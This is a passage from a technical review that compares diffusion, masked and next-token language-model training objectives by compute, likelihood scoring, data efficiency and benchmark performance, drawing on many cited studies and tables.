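The objectives also differ in how much compute they need to process a sequence. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, but this leaves out the comparisons attention makes between positions. Bidirectional attention makes about twice as many of these as causal attention. Block diffusion, as usually implemented, runs both a clean and a masked copy of the text through the network. The table applies the formulas of Wang and colleagues to a model with 113 million parameters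 outside its embeddings, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Objective | Predictions per sequence | Operations per sequence (trillions) | Operations per prediction (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 2,047 | 1.92 | 0.9 |
| Masked language modelling, 15% | about 307 | 2.15 | 7.0 |
| Masked diffusion | about 1,024 | 2.15 | 2.1 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 32 | about 1,024 | 3.55 | 3.5 |

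The table shows that "the same amount of training" has several meanings, and which model does better can depend on which one is used. The last column is not a ranking of efficiency, because a prediction that draws on both sides of a gap may teach a network something different from one that draws only on the left, and a diffusion model gets new gaps each time it trains on a text.

Suppose block diffusion reaches a given loss after one billion tokens and next-token prediction reaches it after 1.4 billion. (These token counts are invented, but the operation counts below are based on the table.) Block diffusion is ahead at equal tokens. But it has used 1.73 × 10¹⁸ operations against 1.31 × 10¹⁸, so next-token prediction is ahead at equal computation. If the block diffusion code keeps the processors 50% busier, block diffusion finishes first and is ahead at equal wall-clock time. All three comparisons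 use models of equal size, which may favour one objective, because the best size for a given budget depends on the objective. Wang and colleagues addressed this by training most models at seven to ten sizes for each budget and comparing the best loss for each objective.

"Equal tokens" is also ambiguous when training repeats its data. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both kinds of model for 20,000 steps on 50 million tokens of children's stories, about six and a half passes over the data. The diffusion run took only 4.7% longer. The next-token model learned faster but began to overfit by step 14,000, whereas the diffusion model was still improving at the end, so the result depends on whether training stops early or late. When text is scarce and computation is plentiful, it is more useful to compare how much each objective can learn from the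 same text. When text is plentiful, it is more useful to compare them on the same amount of computation, and a different model may come out ahead.

### Likelihoods that do not measure the same thing

The likelihood bound can make a diffusion model look worse than it is when compared with a next-token model, whose likelihood is computed exactly. *DUEL* (Turok and colleagues, 2026) removes this mismatch for models that choose their next position by a fixed rule, such as "fill in the most confident position first". To replay generation on a real text, the evaluator repeatedly uses the rule to pick a position, records the probability the model gives to the true token there, and then reveals that token. Since the rule allows only one order for each text, the product of these probabilities is the exact likelihood.

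On web text, a small masked diffusion model had a perplexity of at most 22.98 according to the upper bound and 21.86 when scored exactly, compared with 17.54 for a matched next-token model. Exact scoring also removes a sizeable part of the reported compute multiple. But the two scores apply to different ways of generating text, because the bound assumes a random order and the exact score assumes a specific rule for choosing the order. A different rule would give a different exact score.

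Comparing one bound with another is no more reliable. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers* that the gap between the bound and the likelihood varies between kinds of diffusion model and usually can't be computed. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model at 1.7 billion parameters. One of them, Duo, learns to repair text in which random tokens have replaced the originals. It had worse perplexity than the next-token and masked diffusion models but beat both on GSM8K after fine-tuning.

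### Judging samples by another model's perplexity

Instead of comparing likelihoods, many studies measure generative perplexity, which is based on how well another model, usually GPT-2 Large, predicts text written by the diffusion model. By this measure, masked diffusion models seemed to outperform next-token models if they generated text in enough steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, traced the result to a rounding problem.

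The diffusion code picks a token at random by adding noise to each option's log-probability and taking the largest total. The noise is $g=-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, this picks each option with its assigned probability. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, so $g$ cannot exceed about 16.6, compared with about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

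Only one draw in 17 million should exceed the lower cap on the noise, but a fully masked text of 1,024 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, needs about 51 million draws at every step. Each position can also stay masked, and when generation takes thousands of small steps, that option has nearly all the probability. An unlikely token can then be chosen only if its noise is extreme, which the cap rules out. The model therefore keeps choosing common tokens, much as if someone had lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options.

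Zheng and colleagues generated text in 2,048 steps with each version of the code. They also measured the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, which falls as a text becomes more repetitive.

| Arithmetic used to pick tokens | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |

The last row confirms that the limit was the cause, because nothing else changed. Masked diffusion models had appeared better because their output was less varied. In the paper's wider tests with corrected code, they had generative perplexities of around 100, while comparable next-token models stayed below 40.

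Generative perplexity is flawed even with better arithmetic, because the best possible score goes to a generator that always writes the one text most predictable to the judge model. Reporting entropy as well catches a text that repeats one word, but little more. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. This untrained program had a generative perplexity of 19.6 and an entropy of 5.93, while a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters had 20.7 and 5.32. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that, for any generator of texts of equal length, there is another that writes at most three of those texts and has exactly the same generative perplexity and entropy.

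Pynadath and colleagues show that small changes in temperature can reverse the ranking of real models. They recommend comparing whole curves of perplexity against entropy, which avoids the arbitrary choice of temperature but still assumes that variety within a text tracks variety between texts. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary trained models, but it fails completely for Franca and Tong's list.

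### Decoding settings and multiple-choice scores

A diffusion model's benchmark score depends on how many steps it takes, how long an answer it has room for, and which positions it fills first. Bertolani and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream did badly at maths and coding when they filled many positions per step, and improved steadily with more steps. Their main results give each model's score under its best configuration. This favours models with more settings to try, unless the researchers choose the settings on separate questions. These scores also don't show how much computation each model used. In their GSM8K measurements, Qwen3-8B used 19 trillion operations to generate its output and LLaDA used 25,358 trillion, equivalent to about a thousand full passes through its network.

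On a multiple-choice test, the model has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. There are several ways to compute that probability for a diffusion model, but only one obvious way for a next-token model. *DUEL* replaced the bound on likelihood with the exact likelihood, which raised LLaDA's accuracy on all six tasks, by as much as 9.7 points. Nie, Min and colleagues gained 2.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, by revealing each candidate answer in the order that gave its own tokens the highest probability. They acknowledge that the result is not a likelihood, because the order depends on the answer being tested.

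Bertolani and colleagues scored one converted model, Fast-dLLM, by masking the whole answer and predicting all its tokens at once. It got 30.8% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, although it had the best coding score of the five diffusion models. They interpret the low HellaSwag score as a weakness of block diffusion in linguistic tasks. The scoring rule is another possible cause, because it ignores how the tokens of an answer depend on one another. However, a second model scored 69.7% under the same rule.

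### A checklist for comparisons

- Do the models share an attention pattern? If not, did the researchers also test a change of attention alone?
- Did both models train on the same text, with the same tokeniser and the same number of passes?
- Which budget did the researchers equalise, and would the ranking survive a different choice?
- Did each objective get its own search for model size, learning rate, weight decay and stopping point?
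- Is the diffusion model native, and do the scores come from before any post-training?
- Are both likelihoods exact? If the study judges samples, does it measure variety between texts as well as within them?
- Did the researchers fix the decoding settings and scoring rules before the test, and how much computation did each answer take?
- Is the difference larger than the variation between repeated training runs?

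A laboratory with enough money can solve several of these problems by training both models from scratch on the same text and skipping the post-training. Scoring errors are even cheaper to fix, because researchers can often rescore existing models. Attention and tuning are the hardest to equalise. Causal attention makes prediction in any order harder, while bidirectional attention prevents next-token prediction from learning from every position in one pass, so no single attention pattern is fair to both. Researchers have also spent far longer improving recipes for next-token models, and no search can rule out a better recipe for the alternative, so a measured gap is always partly a gap between the best recipes known at the time.

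## Matched training runs of diffusion and next-token models

The most closely matched studies train both kinds of model from scratch on the same text and compare them at equal computation. Most use IsoFLOP analysis, named after the floating-point operations (FLOPs) that researchers count to measure training computation.

The method starts from a fixed budget. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁰ operations will train a model of 250 million parameters on 67 billion tokens, or a model of one billion parameters on 17 billion. A very small model can't absorb that much text, and a very large one gets too little of it, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Researchers train several sizes, fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size, and take its lowest point as the best loss for that budget. They then repeat this for other budgets. The best losses usually lie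 close to a power law,

$$\mathcal{L}^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the number of operations and $\alpha$ is a small negative number. Comparing two such curves at the same loss gives the compute multiple.

For example, according to the power laws that Wang and colleagues fitted, a masked diffusion model reaches a loss of about 2.78 nats per token with 10²⁰ operations. A next-token model reaches the same loss with about 7.8 × 10¹⁸, so the diffusion model needs 12.8 times as much computation. With 10²⁰ operations, the next-token model would reach 2.38. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 4%, so a 1% error in a measured loss changes the multiple by about 17%.

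Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, made the first such estimate for masked diffusion and found a multiple of about 16, using budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The multiple stayed roughly constant as budgets grew because the two kinds of model improved at similar rates. The best diffusion model for a given budget was about half the size of the best next-token model. The multiple was lower than the 64 an earlier study had found for continuous diffusion, which adds noise to token vectors instead of masking tokens, but it still made training a large diffusion model from scratch look prohibitively expensive.

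### Taking the factor of 16 apart

Part of the gap came from scoring the diffusion models with a likelihood bound instead of an exact likelihood. *DUEL* computes exact likelihoods without retraining, so it could score the models that Nie and colleagues had released. At 10²⁰ operations, the diffusion loss fell from the bound of 2.897 to an exact value of 2.825 when the models revealed tokens from left to right, compared with a next-token loss of 2.436. This small correction reduced the multiple from 15.9 to 9.4.

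Exact scoring doesn't work for models that revise their tokens, but where it applies, it seems to track text quality. In a blind comparison of generation procedures, a language model judge had a clear preference in 14 pairs. The preferred procedure had the better exact score in all 14, but the better generative perplexity in only eight.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a much larger study, with about 1,700 models. They compared next-token prediction with full-sequence masked diffusion and with block diffusion at four block sizes. They trained each block model in two architectures. The standard one runs a clean and a masked copy of the text through the whole network. The other divides the layers into an encoder, which reads only clean text, and a decoder, which fills in the masked block, so each training step takes less compute. The table lists the compute multiples at 10²⁰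 operations.

| Block size | Standard, bound | Standard, exact | Encoder–decoder, bound | Encoder–decoder, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 | – | – |
| 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The multiple falls by a factor of 5.9 from the highest figure to the lowest. Exact scoring accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the encoder–decoder architecture for another 1.4 at block size 4. The remaining factor of 3.1 comes from cutting the text into blocks of four, which changes the objective. Smaller blocks narrow the gap by making the model more autoregressive. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

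That bias is strong. In a text of 2,048 tokens cut into blocks of four, only 0.15% of token pairs lie within one block, and for every other pair the model always predicts the earlier token first. Even with blocks of 32, the order is fixed for 98.5% of pairs, yet the multiple is still 9.6. The pairs whose order can still vary are close neighbours, which suggests that much of the extra compute needed for random order comes from predicting nearby words out of sequence. Some of the remaining multiple is unrelated to order, however, because the standard block architecture processes two copies of the text. It would use roughly twice as much compute per step as a next-token model even with single-token blocks.

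The multiple has shrunk a great deal, mostly because the objective moved towards next-token prediction. There is also no sign that it disappears with scale. Wang and colleagues trained a few models with 3 × 10²⁰ operations, three times the largest budget they used to fit their scaling laws. The encoder–decoder model with blocks of 32 had a loss 0.297 nats higher than the next-token model, almost exactly the 0.294 that the laws predicted.

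The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, partly because all the runs used a single random seed. *DUEL* and Wang and colleagues both scored full-sequence masked diffusion exactly, and got multiples of 9.4 and 12.8. But they used different decoding orders, counted operations differently, and calculated the multiple in opposite directions. *DUEL* extrapolated to the budget at which diffusion would match the best next-token loss, which is far beyond any budget in the data. Wang and colleagues found the smaller budget at which next-token prediction matches diffusion, which is within their measured range.

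Other kinds of diffusion need even more computation. Sahoo and colleagues found that uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them, needs 23 times as much computation as next-token models. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports a multiple of 20 for a continuous model. Both studies found a multiple of about 14 for masked diffusion, the lowest among the diffusion methods in each. This ranking may change with larger budgets, since *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that uniform-state diffusion improved slightly faster than masked diffusion as budgets grew. The ranking also relies on likelihood bounds, which may not be equally tight.

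Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest two reasons why next-token prediction is so efficient. A next-token model trains on the same order of prediction at every update, and it learns from every token in a sequence, while a diffusion model learns from only about half. The second reason might account for a factor of about two. Most of the factor of 12.8 would then come from the variety and difficulty of the predictions. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that next-token models learn shuffled text less well than text in its original order.

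### When the text runs out

All these experiments had enough text that the models saw each passage only once, so the 16-fold gap could mean either that diffusion needs 16 times more computation or that it needs more text. To test which, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on only 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes.

After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size that scaling laws recommend, the diffusion model had a much higher loss than the next-token model (10.65 against 7.07). But with more passes, the next-token models soon began to overfit. Their best loss was 3.71, after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. The fitted estimate of how many passes a model can make before repetition stops helping was about 500 for diffusion and about 31 for next-token prediction.

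Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with larger models and more text.

| Study | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Where diffusion overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 7 million to 2.5 billion | 100 million | up to 800 | At about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, by their fitted formula |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 64 to 192 | During the run, later with more text |
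| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 10 or 96 billion | about 10, or 1 | Not within the run |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 1 billion | 96 | During the run, earlier for larger models |
| Ni and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 10 billion, mostly Python code | about 150 | Early on one coding test, near the end on another |

In the formula of Prabhudesai and colleagues, the computation diffusion needs to catch up with next-token prediction grows as the 2.17th power of the number of distinct tokens, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the computation. They fitted the formula to datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens, too narrow a range to predict how much computation diffusion would need with trillions.

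Diffusion models also did better on benchmarks. Trained on 500 million tokens, a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters beat the best next-token model on seven of nine tests. Ni and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter diffusion model for 480 passes over one billion tokens and got 56% on HellaSwag, against 41% for next-token prediction. They estimate that diffusion needs at least 100 times as much training computation as next-token prediction to reach its full potential. Diffusion models also eventually overfit, and they do so sooner with larger models and less training text.

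Vicentino's small comparison on children's stories fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence by itself because the diffusion model had 32% more parameters and Vicentino trained each model only once. In a sample of 1,000 stories from each model, 3.3% of the next-token stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion stories. Nearly all the next-token stories started with "Once", while many diffusion stories started in the middle of a scene. This difference is hard to interpret because Vicentino generated the diffusion stories with a repetition penalty and a higher starting temperature, and because the mid-scene openings may show that the diffusion model failed to learn how such stories begin.

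### Random masking as regularisation

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the crossover to training diffusion models to predict tokens in many different orders. But random masking may simply make the text harder to memorise, in which case any good regulariser would have the same effect.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this possibility by hiding input tokens from next-token models and by dropping random attention weights, but neither helped. They then trained next-token models on several orderings of each text. Loss improved with each added ordering, and with 16 orderings it approached that of the diffusion models. Ni and colleagues found that two forms of regularisation did help. One was hiding between 10% and 90% of the input tokens, and the other was dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step. Even with the best settings, the next-token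 models fell short of diffusion.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* reports a different result from models with 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 120 passes over three billion tokens. One model combined the two objectives by predicting each next token from the text to its left, with some of that text randomly masked as in diffusion. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

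| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.83 |
| Next-token prediction from randomly masked text | 47.98 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next-token prediction, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 |

The second and third models differed by only 0.1 points, and their validation losses were nearly identical. Once the input was masked, predicting tokens in any order with context from both sides added almost nothing. Ordinary regularisation did better than either.

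This result conflicts with the two earlier studies, perhaps because the studies masked text differently. The ablation drew a new masking rate between zero and one for every text, as diffusion does, whereas Ni and colleagues fixed the rate for a whole training run. The ablation is also not a fair comparison, because the diffusion model kept the default weight decay of 0.1 and had no dropout.

Xu and colleagues saw the diffusion advantage disappear under strong weight decay at 140, 257 and 664 million parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay for next-token models trained on a fixed supply of text is 30 times the usual value. The studies that reported the crossover had stayed close to the usual value, so poor regularisation probably explains most of their results too. But Xu and colleagues compared the two objectives on only 100 million tokens,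 so their result does not show whether the advantage would also disappear in runs as large as the 10-billion-token coding experiment.

Masking seems to add a small benefit that weight decay cannot. Xu and colleagues took next-token models with strong weight decay and added a second next-token loss, computed on a masked copy of each text. The loss fell at every model size and with every random seed, though only from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the addition helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Ni and colleagues had credited diffusion with an advantage of more than three times, but in a comparison without strong regularisation.

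Varied prediction tasks may help too. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a next-token model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes over the data and then rose. Training on half the texts backwards lowered the minimum to 3.910. Sometimes training the model to predict a token up to five places ahead lowered it to 3.870, provided that the model still predicted the next token most of the time. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered it to 3.841, and combining all three methods, with less replacement, lowered it to 3.805. But the weight decay in these experiments was only 0.033, so stronger regularisation might have produced much of the same gain.

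### What a loss curve leaves out

These experiments are fairly firm evidence that when text is plentiful, next-token prediction learns the distribution of text with several times less computation than any diffusion objective tested so far. They also indicate that when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, diffusion overfits less by default, but good regularisation removes most or all of this advantage.

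The effect on abilities is less clear. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ranking the models by average accuracy on eight benchmarks gave broadly the same order as ranking them by loss. But Nie and colleagues found that a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters beat a next-token model of the same size on four of eight benchmarks after the same amount of training computation. With a 16-fold disadvantage in learning, the diffusion model should have won on fewer. A guidance technique that raised its scores on all eight benchmarks may have contributed to this result, and small models do not differ much on such tests anyway.

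A model can get better at answering questions while its validation loss gets worse. Ni and colleagues tracked a one-billion-parameter next-token model through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, but the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions kept growing. They suggest that the model had become overconfident about some stretches of text. Overconfidence raises the loss sharply wherever the model is wrong, but may not change which answer it rates most likely. A diffusion model may therefore overtake a next-token model on loss at one point and on a particular task at another.

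Models with similar average losses can also differ substantially on individual tokens. Xu and colleagues compared their largest model with and without the extra masked loss, token by token. The average losses differed by only 0.03 nats, but the model with the masked loss was better by at least one nat on 6.6% of tokens and worse by at least one nat on 5.4%. This means that on about one token in eight, the probabilities the two models assigned to the correct token differed by a factor of at least 2.7. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two runs of the same recipe.

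The same comparison shows why a few benchmark scores cannot make up for the missing evidence. The masked loss raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%. Guessing would get about 50%, and Wang and colleagues excluded BoolQ from their average because models of this size do no better than chance on it.

A compute multiple compares models only on how well they predict whole texts. Masked diffusion requires a model to learn extra predictions, such as factoring the product of two primes. The multiple includes the compute spent learning these predictions but doesn't measure the abilities that result.

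## Masked and causal pretraining compared on language-understanding tasks

A masked language model assigns no probability to a whole text, so researchers compare masked language modelling with next-token prediction on tasks rather than by a compute multiple. According to Charpentier and Samuel's *GPT or BERT* (2024), BERT clearly beat the first GPT model in 2018 after both were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of a task. The usual explanation was that a model classifying or searching a text has all of it available, and only BERT could use the words on both sides of each position. Researchers call BERT-style models encoders and GPT-style models decoders.

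Interest moved to decoders in 2020, when GPT-3 performed new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. This in-context learning made fine-tuning unnecessary for many purposes. Decoders also generate text with less computation, because causal attention lets them reuse their computations for earlier tokens, while a bidirectional model has to redo them whenever the text grows. It is still standard to describe encoders as good at classification and decoders as good at generation, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does. But BERT, GPT-3 and their successors differed in size, training text and training computation as well as in objective.

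### Two controlled studies

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin suite, which pairs an encoder with a decoder at six sizes from 17 million to one billion parameters. The two models in each pair used the same text, layers and training recipe, and differed only in objective and attention. Most pairs trained on about two trillion tokens, and the largest pair on a third as many. Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the opposite objective, usually for another 50 billion tokens. The table gives results at 400 million parameters.

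| Training | MNLI | Retrieval | Average of ten "generative" tasks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 6.4 |
| Next-token | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 | 18.3 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 | 7.7 |
| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 13.3 |

In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the retrieval test, it finds passages that answer a search query. TriviaQA, one of the ten generative tasks, consists of quiz questions with no reference text.

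These results support the traditional division between encoders and decoders. Across the six sizes, the encoder's lead on MNLI stayed between 1.9 and 3.6 points, while its deficit on the generative tasks grew from 1.3 points to 8.3. However, the ten tasks are only loosely labeled "generative", since most are multiple-choice questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder was two points ahead of the decoder, but the decoder led at one billion.

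Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models on up to about 150 billion tokens and fine-tuned all of them with bidirectional attention, including those pretrained with causal attention. These are their averages for models with 610 million parameters and a masking rate of 40%.

| Task | Masked | Next-token | Next-token for a quarter of training, then masked |
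|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 87.0 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 62.8 | 42.1 | 67.8 |
| Retrieval | 79.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |

Next-token prediction did no worse than masked prediction at labelling names, a task that may depend less on distant context. Nearly two-thirds of the 21-point gap in question answering comes from one of the three datasets, ReCoRD, on which the next-token model scored 0.4 and the masked model 39.9. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, a more familiar test of the same kind, where the next-token model scored 69.4 and the masked model 77.8.

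### Training on both objectives

After 5,000 training steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the next-token model scored 65.2 on retrieval and the masked model scored 54.5. By 40,000 steps the masked model had overtaken it. The next-token model probably learned faster at first because it had more predictions to learn from in each text.

This suggests starting with next-token prediction and then switching to masking, and the last column of the table shows that the switch helped on all four kinds of task. But part of the gain depends on the masking rate. A masked-only model with a rate of 20% scored 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on names and 65.0 on question answering. That removes almost half of the switch's advantage on question answering and about two-thirds of it on classification and names. The 20% model did worse at retrieval, with 77.0. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues pretrained each configuration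 only once, so their error bars cover variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

The two studies disagree about converting a finished decoder into an encoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave both of their finished models another 52 billion tokens of masked training, and the former decoder then scored higher on classification, 88.4 to 87.5. In the Ettin suite, a similar amount of masked training did not improve the decoder's MNLI score. Weller and colleagues attribute the first study's result to its short pretraining of 100 billion tokens, when next-token prediction still benefits from learning faster early on. The extra training was also about half as long as the original pretraining in the first study, but only about a fortieth as long in Ettin. Developers still build encoders this way, and *NeoMME* (2026) lists LFM2.5-Encoder and BidirLM as recent examples.

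Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found that even an existing encoder can benefit from a period of next-token prediction (*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*). Using the same data and computation, they adapted encoders to biomedical text either by masked training throughout or by next-token prediction followed by a short return to masking. On eight French tasks, the detour raised the average score of a 150-million-parameter model from 58.9 to 61.6. In English, where the original model had probably already seen biomedical text, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points.

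To find where the benefit arose, they froze parts of the French network during the next-token phase. Freezing the lowest eight layers cut the score to 59.3, while freezing seven middle layers left it at 61.2. The finished encoder uses bidirectional attention and never predicts a next token, so the next-token phase must have improved what the network learned, and the lower layers had to change for that to happen.

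Charpentier and Samuel mixed the objectives throughout training, using one set of parameters for both. In their model, GPT-BERT, the output at each position predicts the next token under either objective. In a 1:1 mixture, for example, half of the training uses causal attention on intact text, and the other half uses bidirectional attention on text with masked tokens. GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits the training text to 10 or 100 million words. According to the *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), combining the objectives clearly improved on baselines trained with only one.

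Later rounds have not established that mixing the two objectives is best. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a purely masked model won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025, though mixed and diffusion-style models were also strong. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the top two of 18 entries were encoders and the third was a decoder. These rankings are weak evidence about the objective because the entries also differ in many other ways. The conditions also favour masking. The diffusion experiments had already shown that random masking reduces overfitting when text is scarce, and GPT-BERT's larger version processed about 31 billion tokens by making well over 100 passes through a corpus of 100 million words.

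### Objective or attention?

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) treats architecture and objective as separate choices, but encoders and decoders normally differ in both. GPT-BERT can run with either causal or bidirectional attention, so attention can be varied after pretraining. Charpentier and Samuel trained a series of these models on different mixtures of the masked and causal objectives, then fine-tuned each on MNLI twice, once with each kind of attention.

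Bidirectional attention added 0.7 points for the model trained only on next-token prediction, which is within the noise. It added 1.2 points when a sixteenth of the training was masked, and more than three with larger shares. Access to later words is therefore of little use to a network that has not been trained to use them. Masked training also helped when all the models used causal attention, which excludes later words. The best of these models had spent between half and three-quarters of their training on masked prediction.

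In the converted Ettin models, the original pretraining seems to have mattered more on MNLI than the final attention pattern. Encoders switched to next-token prediction still beat the ordinary decoders at all six sizes, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. If these models used causal attention in fine-tuning, as their new objective implies, they kept between a third and three-quarters of the encoders' lead after losing bidirectional attention. Decoders converted the other way gained bidirectional attention but stayed within a point of their earlier scores.

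The pattern is different on retrieval, where a little further training was enough to gain or lose most of the encoder's advantage. Decoders converted to encoders closed at least 65% of the gap, and encoders converted to decoders fell to about the decoder's level.

Neither result fully isolates the effect of the objective, because the original pretraining also differed in attention. Attention does have its own effect. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) converted a next-token model to masked diffusion and, in a matched comparison, reduced perplexity from 34.1 to 28.7 by allowing bidirectional attention over the text to be generated. Fully separating the two effects for language understanding would require pretraining a masked model with causal attention and fine-tuning it in the same way, which none of these studies did.

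### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning was long the main argument for next-token models. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) showed that a masked model can do it too, without further training. Samuel used DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder released a month after GPT-3. To generate text, he put three masks and an end-of-text marker after the prompt, had the model fill in the first mask, and repeated. With only one mask, the model tends to end the sentence at once, because the end marker comes right after the mask.

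| Tasks, with one example in the prompt | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion | GPT-3, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Choosing an ending or a referent | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Translation (BLEU score) | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA | 14.3 | 26.5 |

Going from no examples in the prompt to several raised DeBERTa's average SuperGLUE score by 4.2 points and GPT-3's by 4.1. This is good evidence that in-context learning does not require next-token prediction.

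The differences in performance level are harder to interpret. DeBERTa used over three times as much training computation as GPT-3, on a much smaller and cleaner body of English text, which may explain its weak translation. DeBERTa beat GPT-3 by nine points on HellaSwag, but in the matched Ettin pair with 400 million parameters, the decoder beat the encoder by 7.5. The reversal may come from the unequal training or from different scoring methods. Samuel scored each word of a candidate ending with most of the later words visible, while Weller and colleagues placed the masks at the end of the text.

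Smaller studies suggest the same about in-context learning itself. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu and Xie, 2026) derives upper bounds of the same order on the error of both kinds of model. These bounds don't show that the actual errors are equal, but in the paper's experiments on learning simple functions from examples, a masked model performed comparably to a GPT-2-style one. Charpentier and Samuel gave their BabyLM models 20 labelled film reviews in the prompt. With causal attention, models trained on only one objective did worse than always giving the more common answer, while the mixed models did slightly better, by 0.5 to 5.7 points.

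### Missing knowledge or difficult access?

A low score can mean that a model never learned something, or that the test makes it hard for the model to use what it learned. The ReCoRD results are a clear example of the second. The next-token model scored 0.4 after direct fine-tuning, and a new model trained for 12,000 steps on masked prediction scored 2.9. But when the next-token model received 12,000 steps of masked training, it scored 46.8, almost as high as the 48.7 of a masked model given the same extra training. The next-token model must already have learned most of what the task required, but it needed practice at using context from both sides.

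Brief fine-tuning probably exaggerates other gaps as well. At one billion parameters, masked pretraining beat next-token pretraining on MNLI by 12.5 points in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, but by only 1.9 in the Ettin suite. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each, with an attention pattern that the next-token model had not used in pretraining. The Ettin team allowed up to four passes over the whole dataset, though their models had also had much more pretraining.

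Factual recall is the most likely place for a real difference in knowledge between masked and causal models. Samuel suggests that masked training rewards a network less for memorising facts, because the surrounding text often supplies them. If the mask hides "France" in "Paris is the capital of France" and the next sentence mentions the French government, the model can fill the gap without having memorised the fact. A decoder reading left to right has to predict "France" before it reaches the next sentence.

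The Ettin scores on TriviaQA partly support this explanation. The 400-million-parameter decoder's score fell from 18.3 to 7.7 after masked training. The model is unlikely to have forgotten most of its facts while training on 50 billion tokens of good text, so generating answers through masks probably hides knowledge it still has. The encoder's score rose from 6.4 to 13.3 after next-token training, which lets it answer the same way as the decoder. That closed more than half of the original gap, although the encoder may have learned some of the answers during the extra training. The remaining five points are the best evidence here that masked training stores fewer facts, though longer next-token training might have closed that gap too.

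## How full-scale diffusion models score against next-token models

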